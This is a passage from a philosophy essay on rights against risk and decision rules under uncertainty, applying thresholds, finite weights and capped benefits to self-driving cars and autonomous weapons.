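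Lazar cites Michael Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), among other works, on rights against risk. Zimmerman's evidence-relative view of obligation gives a reason to go further and drop the right against harm altogether. If every right matches somebody's duty, and duties depend on the evidence, the neighbour never had a right that the cook not light her stove. The main drawback of relying on risk alone is that the neighbour has no complaint despite having died.

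The two rights give these results for the car:

| What happens | Wronged, if the right is against harm | Wronged, if the right is against undue risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of a person; the shape is a bag | Nobody | Nobody |
| 3% chance of a person; a person is there and the wheels miss her | Nobody | That person |
| 3% chance of a person; the car kills her | That person | That person |
| One-in-a-billion chance of a person; the car kills her | That person, unless something justifies the breach | Nobody |

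In the first row, driving on at a 3% risk was wrong by the evidence-relative standard, but a right needs somebody to hold it, and nobody was on the road. Lazar similarly concludes that a demolition worker is blameworthy but wrongs nobody if she blows up a building she thinks is probably occupied, when it is empty and nobody had any prospect of being inside. If anyone has a complaint about the car's conduct on the empty road, it is the people who must cross in front of such cars on other nights.

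Whoever writes the specification can recognise both a right against risk and a right against harm. The right against risk suits the software's instructions, because the software has to act before anyone knows the facts. The right against harm explains why the last victim's family may still have a claim.

### Why the right needs limits

An unqualified right against risk would forbid most ordinary activities. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, and going to work with a cold may infect a colleague. Thomson discussed what she called the risk thesis, the claim that imposing any risk of harm infringes a right. David McCarthy accepted it and argued that it has no absurd consequences as long as infringing a right is sometimes justified.

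*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to the paralysis problem. One is to set a threshold below which risks infringe no right, and Song (2019) defends a view of this type in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*. The other is to deny that rights are absolute and hold that every infringement creates a duty to compensate. Taken literally, the second reply implies that a careful driver owes compensation to everyone she passes. A threshold avoids this result, but someone has to decide where to set it.

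Steigleder holds that every person has a right not to face a risk of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. Neither right can eliminate the other, because the same people sometimes impose risks and sometimes face them. Steigleder therefore sorts risks into two classes.

- **F-risks** (risks to freedom) are generally permissible, because forbidding them would restrict people too much. Some threaten only moderate or fully repairable harm, such as spilling coffee on a borrowed book that the borrower can replace. Others threaten death, but the agent can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that nothing will happen. Steigleder puts attentive driving here.
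- **W-risks** (risks to well-being) are all the rest. They are generally impermissible unless the people affected have freely agreed, the risk protects somebody's more important right, or it belongs to a social practice that prevents greater risks and protects everyone's rights better. A society that relies on such a practice must also insure the people it injures.

A driver who sees the shape and keeps going at a 3% risk has lost control of the danger. That makes it a W-risk, and saving a few seconds doesn't justify it. The risk from a self-driving fleet is harder to classify. On a single trip, the chance of a fatal misreading may be so low that anyone can be sufficiently certain it won't happen. But if the chance is one in a billion per encounter and the fleet has ten billion encounters a year, the manufacturer should expect about ten deaths a year, so it can't claim the control a careful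 driver has. The fleet's remaining errors look like W-risks, which the manufacturer can justify only by showing that the practice as a whole protects people better than the alternatives. Steigleder allows some inequality in who bears such risks, but rules out endangering one group merely to make another safer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". On this view, drivers may endanger each other because each gains from a system in which all may drive. Steigleder objects that many pedestrians and cyclists never drive, and that it is hard to know whether the different risks people impose on each other balance out.

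Even so, Hansson's principle is useful for judging a machine, because "her advantage" refers to each person and not to the average. Suppose self-driving cars halve pedestrian deaths overall but hit wheelchair users more often than human drivers did. The average pedestrian gains, but the system does not work to the advantage of wheelchair users unless they benefit in some other way. The principle is much harder to satisfy in war. A civilian living near a target shares no equitable system of risk-taking with the attacking army, and she may gain nothing from the attack.

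### Justifying a risk before and after the harm

Hansson's principle leaves open whether the system has to be to a person's advantage in prospect or in how things turn out. It may improve almost everyone's prospects while a few people die because of it. This matters most to contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no individual could reasonably reject. They compare people's objections one by one and do not let many small benefits together outweigh one person's grave loss.

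Frick (2015) illustrates the problem in *Contractualism and social risk* with a case in which a virus threatens a million children and a government can produce only one vaccine.

1. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a lesser injury.
2. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.
3. Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed, but it will not work for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify, and they will die.

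*Ex ante* contractualists, including Frick, judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. They can accept Vaccine 2 if its small risk of death is better for each child than a certain injury. They reject Vaccine 3 because it doesn't offer the 1,000 identified children such a prospect. *Ex post* contractualists judge a policy by how people actually fare. About 1,000 children will also die under Vaccine 2, and each of them loses as much as a child who dies under Vaccine 3. So *ex post* contractualists seem bound to reject both vaccines, and perhaps driving too, since driving is practically certain to kill somebody.

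Each approach has serious critics. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post approach. The rule that lets a hospital kill one patient in six for organs illustrates the danger, because it improves everyone's prospects if nobody knows who will be killed. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends ex post contractualism as a viable option and seeks a way to keep it from forbidding valuable activities.

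*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different problem for ex ante contractualists, who cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If a pedestrian's prospects were enough to justify the practice to her, it is unclear what she can still demand when a car breaks her leg.

Testing can turn a case like Vaccine 2 into one like Vaccine 3. Before engineers test a car's classifier, its errors may seem to threaten every pedestrian equally. If the tests show that it reliably misses people in a certain kind of raincoat, the company knows whom the cars will hit, and it can no longer justify the risk to those people by citing the average pedestrian's prospects. That is the right result, but it would be perverse if the company could have kept its justification by not testing. A justification given beforehand must therefore rest on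 the prospects that a careful investigation would reveal. The person who is hurt also needs an answer afterwards, which should include an offer of compensation.

### Whether a riskier killing wrongs the victim more

Supporters of a right against risk mostly discuss risks that come to nothing. Lazar considers risks that end in a death. In two cases, Allie, the demolition worker, kills Bruce while clearing a site. The chance that somebody was inside was 0.01 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Lazar argues that the second killing is worse even when judged by the facts, because the risk Allie took is one of the facts. On the usual view, the killings are equally bad by the facts, although Allie is more to blame for the second.

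Part of the argument concerns respect. Let B be the commercial value of demolishing the building and V the value of not killing an innocent person. If Allie goes ahead when the chance of killing is p, she treats B as at least as great as p × V, so

V ≤ B / p

If the chance of death is 0.01, her act implies that avoiding the death is worth at most 100 times the profit. If the chance is 0.8, her act implies that it is worth at most 1.25 times the profit, which is a gross insult to Bruce. By the same calculation, someone who saves a few seconds by driving on at a 3% risk of killing a pedestrian values that person's life at no more than about 33 times the time saved.

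Lazar's other argument concerns security, which he understands as avoiding wrongful harm without depending on luck. By acting at a risk of 0.8, Allie shows that she would also act at any lower risk, so Bruce is safe from her only in unusual circumstances. Her act kills him and also harms his security. If Charlie had faced the same risk and survived, Allie would have harmed his security too.

One objection is that all this measures blame. Lazar imagines that somebody has secretly drugged Allie, making her reckless. She then shows Bruce just as much disrespect but is probably blameless, so disrespect does not always imply blame. He also compares two murderers who each load a revolver with 1,000 chambers, one with a single bullet and the other with 999, then spin it and kill. Lazar thinks the second wrongs his victim more, while Derek Parfit thought the number of bullets makes no difference.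 The revolver example is not very persuasive, because the wish to kill dominates both cases, as Lazar partly concedes. The demolition cases are more convincing because Allie has no such wish.

If Lazar is right, the thesis affects whom it is permissible to kill. For example, someone who could save many lives by killing either of two men must kill the one less likely to be innocent. Lazar (2015) applies the idea to war and argues that killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers, because attackers almost always have more reason to expect civilians to be innocent.

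The thesis can also make some killings easier to justify. In one of Lazar's illustrations, intentionally killing an innocent person counts as −100 if he was certain to be innocent and −50 if he seemed certain to be liable, with a linear scale in between. If a man has an even chance of being liable, the expected value of killing him is 0.5 × −75 = −37.5, compared with −50 if killing an innocent person always counted as −100. A goal worth 40 would justify the killing in the first case but not the second. However, if the scale ran from −100 to −150, the expected value would be −62.5, and the same killing would be harder to justify. Lazar's thesis therefore doesn't support giving less weight to mistaken killings in well-researched strikes unless there is a separate argument for the scale.

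The thesis is hard to apply to software. For Lazar, the relevant probability is the agent's own estimate, provided that it is sincere and sane. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby's call, what counts is the low probability she gives to its being human, however stupid that estimate is. A car has no attitude towards the people it might hit. If its classifier mistakes a person for a bag and passes on only the label "bag", the planner's nearest equivalent to a probability that a person is there would be zero. The killing would then look like one of the least serious kind, even though it resulted from the car's worst software error.

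It makes more sense to look for disrespect in the people who chose the rule. If engineers knew that the system discards a 3% chance of a person, releasing it expresses how much they value the people it will meet. If they sincerely and stupidly believed that it never discards such a chance, Lazar's argument gives no reason to call the killing more disrespectful, although they may still be negligent.

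The security argument transfers more easily. Lazar counts only the risk that Allie actually took, and treats her willingness to take a larger one as a fact about her character. For a car, the crucial human act is releasing a rule that covers every risk up to its limit. If the software drives on whenever the risk is below 5%, its makers have committed themselves to accepting risks up to that limit, even if the car kills somebody when the risk is only 1%. An inspector can read the limit in the code if the system has an explicit one.

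### People who look like attackers

Another kind of mistake is what philosophers call mistaken defence. Suppose Allie kills Bruce because she has strong evidence that his camera is a sniper's rifle. Bruce has threatened nobody, so he has kept his right to life. Philosophers disagree mostly about whether Allie loses her right not to be harmed in turn, given that her mistake was reasonable.

In *Collective Responsibility and Liability to Harm in War*, Petersen (2026) traces the disagreement to two ideas of what self-defence is for. Jeff McMahan and others treat it as a way of distributing harm that somebody must suffer. They hold that the harm should fall on a person who gambled before it falls on one who merely had bad luck. Allie gambled that her evidence was accurate, so she is liable if Bruce or somebody else can stop her only by force. On the evidence-relative view, both would be merely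 unlucky, which would not settle who should bear the harm. Petersen concludes that this approach to self-defence requires the fact-relative view.

Jonathan Quong and Susanne Burri treat self-defence as a way of enforcing rights, and hold that a person loses her right against harm by threatening to violate someone else's. Petersen argues that this idea fits both the fact-relative and the evidence-relative view, but that only the evidence-relative view lets people control whether they keep their rights. On the fact-relative view, a person can lose a right because of facts she could not have known. Quong still holds some people liable for reasonable mistakes, such as the homeowner who shot a murderer's harmless double.

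Renée Jorgensen, who published earlier work as Renée Bolinger, argues in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021) that some mistaken acts of self-defense do not violate the apparent attacker's rights. She bases this on people's entitlement to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm. A shared social norm about signals helps determine who must bear that risk. If everyone knows that pointing a gun at a stranger signals an attack, it is fair to expect people not to do it for fun.

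A weapon's classifier may respond to patterns that nobody has announced, such as how long a man stands on a roof or which way he walks. People cannot avoid sending a signal they do not know about. So even if a reasonable human mistake about a pointed gun violates no right, the same defence does not cover a machine's mistake about an unannounced pattern.

### What the target of a machine may do

An innocent woman who sees an armed drone turning towards her may destroy it if she can. The drone has no right to life, and its owner's property claim is slight compared with her claim not to be harmed. She needs no theory of liability to justify destroying it, but she must still consider anyone the wreckage might hit.

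The choice of theory matters if she can save herself only by attacking the operator. On the fact-relative view, an operator who is responsible for sending the drone after her has lost his right not to be harmed. On the evidence-relative view, a well-informed but mistaken operator keeps that right. Petersen argues that she may still defend herself against him, because she also keeps her right despite his mistake, and that he may then defend himself against her. On either view, she may attack him only if it would help save her. Killing him after an autonomous weapon has begun an attack that nobody can call off would be revenge, because it would not stop the attack.

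Petersen limits this tolerance for mistakes. An operator who aims at a supposed attacker believes he is wronging no one, but one who knowingly accepts a bystander's death as the lesser evil expects to infringe her right. Petersen argues that the second operator becomes liable if the evidence for the greater good was false. Petersen protects mistaken defenders because they would otherwise have to risk an unreasonable loss, or fail in a duty, over facts they could not know. This reason is strong for a soldier who thinks someone is about to shoot him. It is weaker for an unmanned drone, which can wait for a better view and lose at most itself, unless other people are in danger while it waits.

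Self-defence may also make an innocent person look guilty. If the woman throws a stone at the drone or runs for cover, its software may raise its estimate of the probability that she is a fighter. She would then lose the rule's protection for using a right that the rule should respect. Engineers can reduce this danger by stopping the software from counting a person's reaction to the machine's threat as evidence of hostility.

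## Turning a constraint into a rule for uncertain cases

A right against undue risk does not by itself specify which risks are undue. An engineer's software needs a rule that allows or forbids an act based on the probability, p, that the act would breach a constraint. Let b be the benefit of going ahead compared with the safest alternative. For the car approaching the shape in its lane, p is 0.03 and b is a few seconds saved. The rules below all take p as given, although estimating it is also hard.

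Philosophers developed most of these rules in response to a challenge to absolutists, who hold that no benefit can justify breaching certain constraints. People who think a large enough benefit can justify a breach also need a rule for uncertain cases, but they have more rules to choose from.

### Any risk, or only certainty

The simplest rule forbids an act whenever p > 0. It gives potential victims the most protection, and nobody has to estimate how large a risk is. But like an unqualified right against risk, it forbids almost everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of a promise that someone may have made years ago and forgotten. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, the rule forbids her even to stay in bed, because doing so might break the promise. Similarly, the rule forbids the car to brake for the shape as well as to drive on,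 because if it brakes, a motorcyclist has a small chance of running into the back of it and dying.

The opposite rule forbids an act only when p = 1. It keeps the constraint absolute in the idealised cases where the agent knows every fact. But sensor evidence is never certain, so the constraint would never apply to a machine. The car could drive into a shape that was 99.9% likely to be a person if somebody gained enough from it.

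Some absolutists hope to avoid this choice by limiting the constraint to intentional harm, because people can supposedly be certain of their own intentions. A pilot who bombs a factory may not know whether he will kill civilians, but he knows that he isn't trying to. Huemer answers that this does not help when the harm is intentional and only the victim's innocence is in doubt. Someone who orders a strike on a man on a roof intends to harm him, but she still has to decide how likely the man's innocence must be before the constraint forbids the strike. Autonomous weapons usually raise the same question.

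### A threshold and two skiers

A more promising rule forbids an act when p > t, where t is a risk threshold between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 0.1% as an example for killing an innocent person, and suggests that different constraints might have different thresholds. The rule permits ordinary driving but forbids firing into a crowd. In Huemer's version, a risk below t is permissible only if the result is good enough to justify it.

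Any particular threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why t should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. This is not a serious problem for engineers, who have to choose many numbers within a reasonable range. The agglomeration problem is more serious because it arises whatever the value of t.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrated it with two skiers who are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a woman with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. She may kill a culpable attacker, but she is under an absolute constraint against killing someone who endangers others innocently. She cannot tell whether either skier knows what he is doing. Suppose that each has a 0.06 chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and that t is 0.10. Each shot passes the test.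 But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.06)² = 1 − 0.8836 = 0.1164

which is above the threshold. So she may shoot the first skier and she may shoot the second, but she may not shoot both.

She could reply that she is performing two acts, each permissible. But suppose she is skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a risk of 0.1164, so the rule forbids it. It is hard to believe that she may kill the two men with two bullets but not with one.

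Two acts can each be permissible but wrong together. Huemer describes a bomb disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but who will set it off if she cuts both. His principle is that if each of two acts is right whether or not the agent performs the other, then it is right to perform both. The bomb case is consistent with this principle because cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. Shooting one skier has no effect on the other, so the threshold rule violates the principle.

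The rule's defenders could apply t to the running total of an agent's risks. Huemer imagines a legal system that punishes defendants only when the chance of their innocence is below a thousandth of t. Over millions of trials, even this cautious system's total risk would exceed t, so the rule would forbid the system. The standard of proof would also depend on irrelevant history, since a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be surer of the next defendant's guilt. Similarly, if two identical cars met identical shapes, the rule might require only the one that had travelled further that year to stop.

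### Counting the risk to each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that t should apply to each person separately. If pᵢ is the chance of violating person i's rights, their rule forbids an act when pᵢ > t for at least one person. The justification is that constraints protect individuals, and the two skiers have no joint claim beyond their individual ones. Each skier faces a risk of 0.06, so under this rule the woman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The rule also explains why a country may have criminal courts, which are nearly certain to convict some innocent people but expose any particular innocent person to only a small risk.

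Huemer replies that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the same reply to a 2016 paper by Smith and Jackson. If a man faces a 6% risk today and another 6% risk tomorrow, his total risk is 11.64%, as with the skiers. Huemer admits that such cases are less common than those in which the risks fall on different people. They may be very common for machines, because a car fleet passes the same residents every day.

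Huemer also thinks the rule can favour spreading a risk over far more victims. Suppose t is 10% and a soldier called Joe can end a just war in one of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took.

1. He shoots the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
2. He bombs a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and a 90% chance of all being combatants.
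3. He programs a computer to choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids only the first option. It permits the third because each innocent person has just a 10% chance of being in the city the computer selects. A rule that permits a million certain deaths but forbids a 10.1% chance of one wrongful death needs at least some further limit on the total.

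*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) has a similar example about driving. If Tenenbaum drives to a shop for running shoes, his car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Obviously he must not drive, even though nobody can predict who will die and each person's risk is therefore about one in seven billion, less than the ordinary risk of killing a passenger on the way.

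The rule also depends on how the machine picks people out. If the car cannot identify which of a city's million residents might be lying in the road, each named resident faces a risk of only about one in a million, even if the shape is certain to be a person. Supporters can sensibly treat "whoever is lying there" as one person with a 3% risk. But if any description of this kind counts, "whoever the virus kills" faces a risk close to 1, and the rule becomes a threshold on the total again. A workable version would cover only people whom the machine can single out when it acts, for example by their position in front of the car, and would leave everyone else to another rule.

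### Whether a threshold can have a principled basis

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers a threshold for killing modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. He thinks deontologists, the philosophers who believe in constraints, will do better to fit their theories into decision theory. The skiers illustrate one obstacle to any such standard. The comparison with courts suggests another, since acquitting a guilty man usually does much less harm than holding fire while ten people die. A fixed threshold forbids the same shots however many people they would save.

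Tarsney defends thresholds in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* by deriving one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of winning at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore take the second ticket.

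Tarsney applies this to someone who may have promised to help her friend Petunia paint a house but would rather go to a big game. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise above every outcome that involves no duty, and ranks breaking one below all of those outcomes. If she made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there is a 50% chance that she promised, her options compare as follows.

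| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without a promise (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the game without a promise (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to be worth any given amount, and for some amounts it is more likely, so she should paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold of 0.5 therefore follows from comparing the options and doesn't have to be chosen separately. In a version where she might not enjoy the game, the threshold falls to 0.4.

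This is an elegant answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but 0.5 is far too high for killing. Tarsney admits that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and he presents the result as a minimum standard that other principles might add to. He also argues that when the agent is uncertain enough about the overall value of her options, the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero and can depend on what is at stake. The derivation supports having some threshold, but an engineer could not use it to set one for a car.

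To solve the skier case, Tarsney proposes that deontologists assess each simple choice separately, and assess a combination only by assessing the choices in it. On this view, the woman who kills both men with one bullet has made two choices, because she could have shot either one alone. If her only options are to kill both men or neither, she makes a single choice with a risk of 0.1164, which is above the threshold and therefore forbidden. So whether she may kill both depends on whether she could have killed just one. Tarsney calls this consequence extremely counterintuitive, but thinks that an absolutist's other options are worse.

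### Fewest breaches first

Under another rule, which has no threshold, the agent chooses the act with the lowest p and considers the benefit, b, only to break ties. This ranks acts lexicographically by the pair (−p, b). The woman watching the skiers would shoot neither of them, because each shot carries a 0.06 chance of a breach and holding fire carries none.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that absolutists can give acceptable verdicts about risk in this way. On his account, an adequate rule must permit some acts that might breach a constraint and forbid some that are not certain to breach one. It must also treat morally equivalent acts alike, however people describe them, and prefer the less wrongful of two equally good acts. He proves that no rule that judges each act on its own against a fixed threshold can meet all these conditions. The dictionary ranking can, because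 it compares each act with the alternatives.

However, this ranking is extremely strict. An ambulance driver taking a dying patient to hospital would have to crawl through the streets if that reduced the chance of hitting a pedestrian by one in a trillion. The patient's death would matter only if both speeds were equally safe for pedestrians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lee-Stronach suggested elsewhere that agents could combine the ranking with a policy of neglecting sufficiently small probabilities. The ambulance could then drive at a normal speed, but the policy needs a cut-off, and a machine that neglects one tiny risk will probably neglect a billion others like it, which together may not be small.

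### A finite weight

Huemer recommends abandoning absolutism and giving each breach a large finite weight W. The agent may then act only if

p × W < b

W is the smallest amount of good that would justify an action certain to breach the constraint. If it is permissible to kill one innocent person only when that would save at least 1,000 others, then W is 1,000 lives. A 0.06 chance of killing an innocent skier then counts as 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 lives lost, and the shot saves only ten people, so the woman should not fire. If W were 100, each shot would count as 6 lives lost and save 10, so she could fire. The same holds for shooting both skiers, which would count as 12 lives lost and save 20.

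Combining the shots doesn't change the result under W, because harms and benefits both add up. The total harm of 12 is based on the expected number of innocent people killed, 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. This is slightly more than the 0.1164 chance that at least one man is innocent, because it counts both deaths if both are innocent. So W avoids the agglomeration problem as long as the benefits of the separate acts can be added together.

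W is as much a matter of judgement as the threshold t, but people can test a proposed value of W against cases without uncertainty by asking how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing one person for certain. They have no similar test for choosing between thresholds of 0.1% and 0.2%.

Some deontologists distrust this approach because it looks like consequentialism. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, thinks this resemblance explains why they have been slow to address risk, and argues that the central principles of simple decision theory should not deter them. Tarsney thinks the approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive, but this seems too harsh. If killing someone counts as 1,000 and failing to prevent a killing counts as 1, an agent will still refuse to kill one person to prevent two murders, as a constraint requires.

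The main loss is that the constraint is no longer absolute. The rule permits an act that is certain to kill an innocent person if it saves enough people, or if it provides enough small conveniences and those count towards b. The formula may also need correcting. Ordinary decision theory gives an outcome the same value whatever its probability, but if Lazar is right that a riskier killing wrongs its victim more, W should rise with p.

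### Capping the benefits

An absolutist can use ordinary decision theory if the total value of the benefits has an upper limit. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their approach with a rule in which saving lives is worth at most 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Under this rule, nobody may take an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, however many others it would save. But a person may take an action that has a probability p of killing one if p × 1,000 is less than the benefit. This means p must always be below 10%, and smaller benefits justify only smaller risks.

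It is unclear why a person's rescue should matter less when many others also benefit. Lee-Stronach replies that the value of doing good partly depends on not doing wrong in the process. The kindness of someone who tortured a child to make other people happy is hardly admirable. This reply explains why an act that is definitely wrong could reduce the value of the good that comes from it, but it does not so easily explain why the tenth person rescued should count for more than the hundredth when the rescuer has probably done nothing wrong.

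The cap can badly distort the value of saving lives. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 10), so that saving ten is worth 50 and saving 20 is worth about 67. Suppose also that each skier's chance of being innocent falls to 0.04. One shot then has 40 counting against it and 50 in its favor, so the woman may fire. Two shots have 80 against them and only 67 in their favor, so she may not fire twice. This does not strictly violate Huemer's principle, because the second shot is wrong if she has already fired the first. But saving the second group of ten then counts for only about 17, merely because the first ten have been saved.

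The cap also makes people very cautious when they are already doing a lot of good. On the same scale, saving 90 people for certain is worth 90, and a 90% chance of saving a million is worth slightly less. Few people would choose to save the 90. The cap works better if it applies only to minor goods such as saved time. If all the time anyone could save is worth at most 1 point, no amount of saved time can justify more than a 0.1% risk of killing someone.

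### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that ethics must account for risk by multiplying a probability by a value. He thinks this makes sense for people who are trying to produce as much of something as possible, but deontologists have rules about what people may do to each other and are not trying to minimise killing. In his view, a change in risk can change which kind of act a person is performing, and each kind has its own rule.

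1. Do not kill.
2. Do not endanger anyone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. It is permissible to impose trivial risks on others for small goods.

Probability helps to separate these kinds of act, but Tenenbaum doubts that it is the only factor. He is a poor driver and a hopeless shot, so he may be more likely to kill a man by driving him somewhere than by firing at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering the man. One difference may be that driving, unlike shooting at people, is essential to many worthwhile activities.

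This approach also explains why people ought to look for more information. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to find out whether her guest is one. Learning that the guest has lived all her life in Texas, and therefore probably eats meat, is not enough. Likewise, a soldier who may kill only culpable attackers has to check whether the man beside a terrorist is a bodyguard or a passer-by. Because Tenenbaum's rule for killing in self-defence depends on knowledge, not a numerical threshold, it never requires adding up the skiers' chances of innocence. A related problem remains, because a soldier may know each time he fires that his target is a culpable attacker, but also know that in a long war he will sooner or later kill an innocent civilian.

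Tenenbaum leaves the boundaries between his categories vague. He thinks a very small difference in risk should not make an impermissible act permissible, but a program has to switch from one answer to the other at some level of risk. Engineers can treat that cut-off as a convention, like a speed limit, which draws a sharp line where the moral difference is gradual. Software therefore still needs numerical thresholds, although Tenenbaum's categories may help engineers decide which threshold each kind of act needs. For example, a car that drives at a shape endangers whoever may be lying there, so it should not have the same threshold as a car that merely passes a row of houses.

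### The manoeuvre, the trip or the release

Suppose, as with the fleet in the discussion of W-risks, that tiny risks add up to ten expected deaths a year, this time from a billion manoeuvres that each have a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies all year is only about one in 22,000. Whether the risk exceeds a threshold depends almost entirely on which act the threshold applies to. In the table below, the threshold t is one in a million, each trip has 50 manoeuvres, and each of 40,000 cars makes 500 trips a year.

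| Act | Chance of at least one death | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| One manoeuvre | 1 in 100 million | Yes |
| One trip | 1 in 2 million | Yes |
| One car's driving for a year | About 1 in 4,000 | No |
| Releasing the software to the fleet for a year | About 99.995% | No |

Human traffic produces similar totals, but millions of drivers make the choices. Tarsney presents an argument against absolutism that shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so independently. If they may, one person may take all thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a single master button, even if the master button is the only one she has. She is then almost certain to kill somebody. It seems to make no further difference if she is guaranteed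 to kill exactly ten innocent people, or if she knows their names. So she may kill ten named people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept.

Tarsney thinks the least implausible step for an absolutist to resist is the one that combines a thousand choices into one. If he is right, his defence of thresholds protects ordinary drivers but not the company. Drivers make separate choices, whereas the company has only the master button, because it cannot decide manoeuvre by manoeuvre whether to release the software. Its engineers might reply that they make several choices, since they can adjust the software separately for rain, darkness and motorways, but each setting still governs many millions of manoeuvres.

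Tenenbaum also thinks a series of acts can differ morally from the individual acts in it, and regards this as an advantage of his view. He imagines taking his dog to work, although a colleague he cannot identify has a severe allergy. She would be in danger only if a lift broke down with her and the dog inside, so an occasional trip is permissible. Then he gets a job operating the lift and takes the dog up and down all day. If the colleague now has a severe reaction, he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence, just as a company that expects ten deaths a year cannot call those deaths coincidences.

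So the release needs its own test, even if every manoeuvre passes, because it is an act of the company's staff, who owe a duty to the people on the road. The manoeuvre still matters, because the software has to choose it. The trip matters mainly when somebody can decide whether to make it, as when an operator considers sending cars out in thick fog.

A threshold for the total chance of a death would be a bad test for the release. Every large fleet would fail it, including one that replaced far more dangerous human drivers, and a manufacturer could pass by dividing itself into thousands of tiny companies. Capping the benefits would be no better. A rule with a cap of 100 and a weight of 1,000 per killing would allow at most 0.1 expected deaths in total. This fleet would reach that limit in less than four days, so the rule would forbid the release even if it saved thousands of lives. One could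 give accidental deaths a much lower weight than intentional killings, but to permit ten deaths a year the weight would have to be below 10, or below 5 for a fleet twice the size.

A finite weight works better, because ten expected deaths count as 10 × W however one divides up the driving. The company would have to show that the fleet's benefits are greater than that, and a separate limit on each person's risk would deal with unequal exposure. If 20 million people share the roads equally, each has about a one in two million chance of being killed by the fleet in a year. Someone who repairs roads at night might face a hundred times that risk. The individual limit protects her, and the weight rules out cases like Tenenbaum's virus, in which each person's risk is tiny but somebody will almost certainly die for the sake of a pair of shoes.

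### The rules applied to the shape in the road

For a single manoeuvre, the rules give these verdicts on driving on at a 3% risk of killing a person to save five seconds.

| Rule | May the car drive on? |
|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | No, but it may not brake either |
| Forbid only certain breaches | Yes, if five seconds is benefit enough |
| Threshold of 5%, for the total or for each person | Yes |
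| Threshold of 0.1% | No |
| Fewest breaches first | No, if braking is safer |
| Finite weight W | No, unless a life is worth less than 167 seconds of delay |
| Benefits capped at 100, a killing at −1,000 | No, unless five seconds is worth more than 30 points |
| Tenenbaum's rules | No, because this endangers someone for a trivial good |

A threshold of 5% would let the car drive on even if braking had no downside. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% gives the right verdict here, but the car could still take a needless risk of 0.09%. The threshold therefore needs to be paired with a duty to avoid needless risk. Tenenbaum accepts something similar in an example with two life-saving pills. One pill causes bad side effects in one case in a million, and the other in two cases in a million. Both risks may be small enough to accept, but it could still be wrong to give someone the more dangerous pill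 when the safer one is available.

Lee-Stronach's condition about equally good acts supports this duty, but it isn't quite strong enough, because driving on does save five seconds. A better version compares the reduction in risk with what it costs. If a safer option has a risk of p′, the car must take it whenever

(p − p′) × W > the benefit it gives up

Suppose that braking reduces the risk of hitting a person from 3% to 0.01% and delays the car by five seconds. The planner in the earlier example had a penalty of 10,000 minutes for hitting a person. With that penalty, the reduction in risk is worth 0.0299 × 10,000 = 299 minutes.

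The car needs both the threshold and the duty to avoid needless risk. If it only weighed risks against benefits, it could take the 3% risk to spare enough passengers a short delay, which a 1% threshold would forbid. The duty requires the car to avoid needless risks even when they are below 1%.

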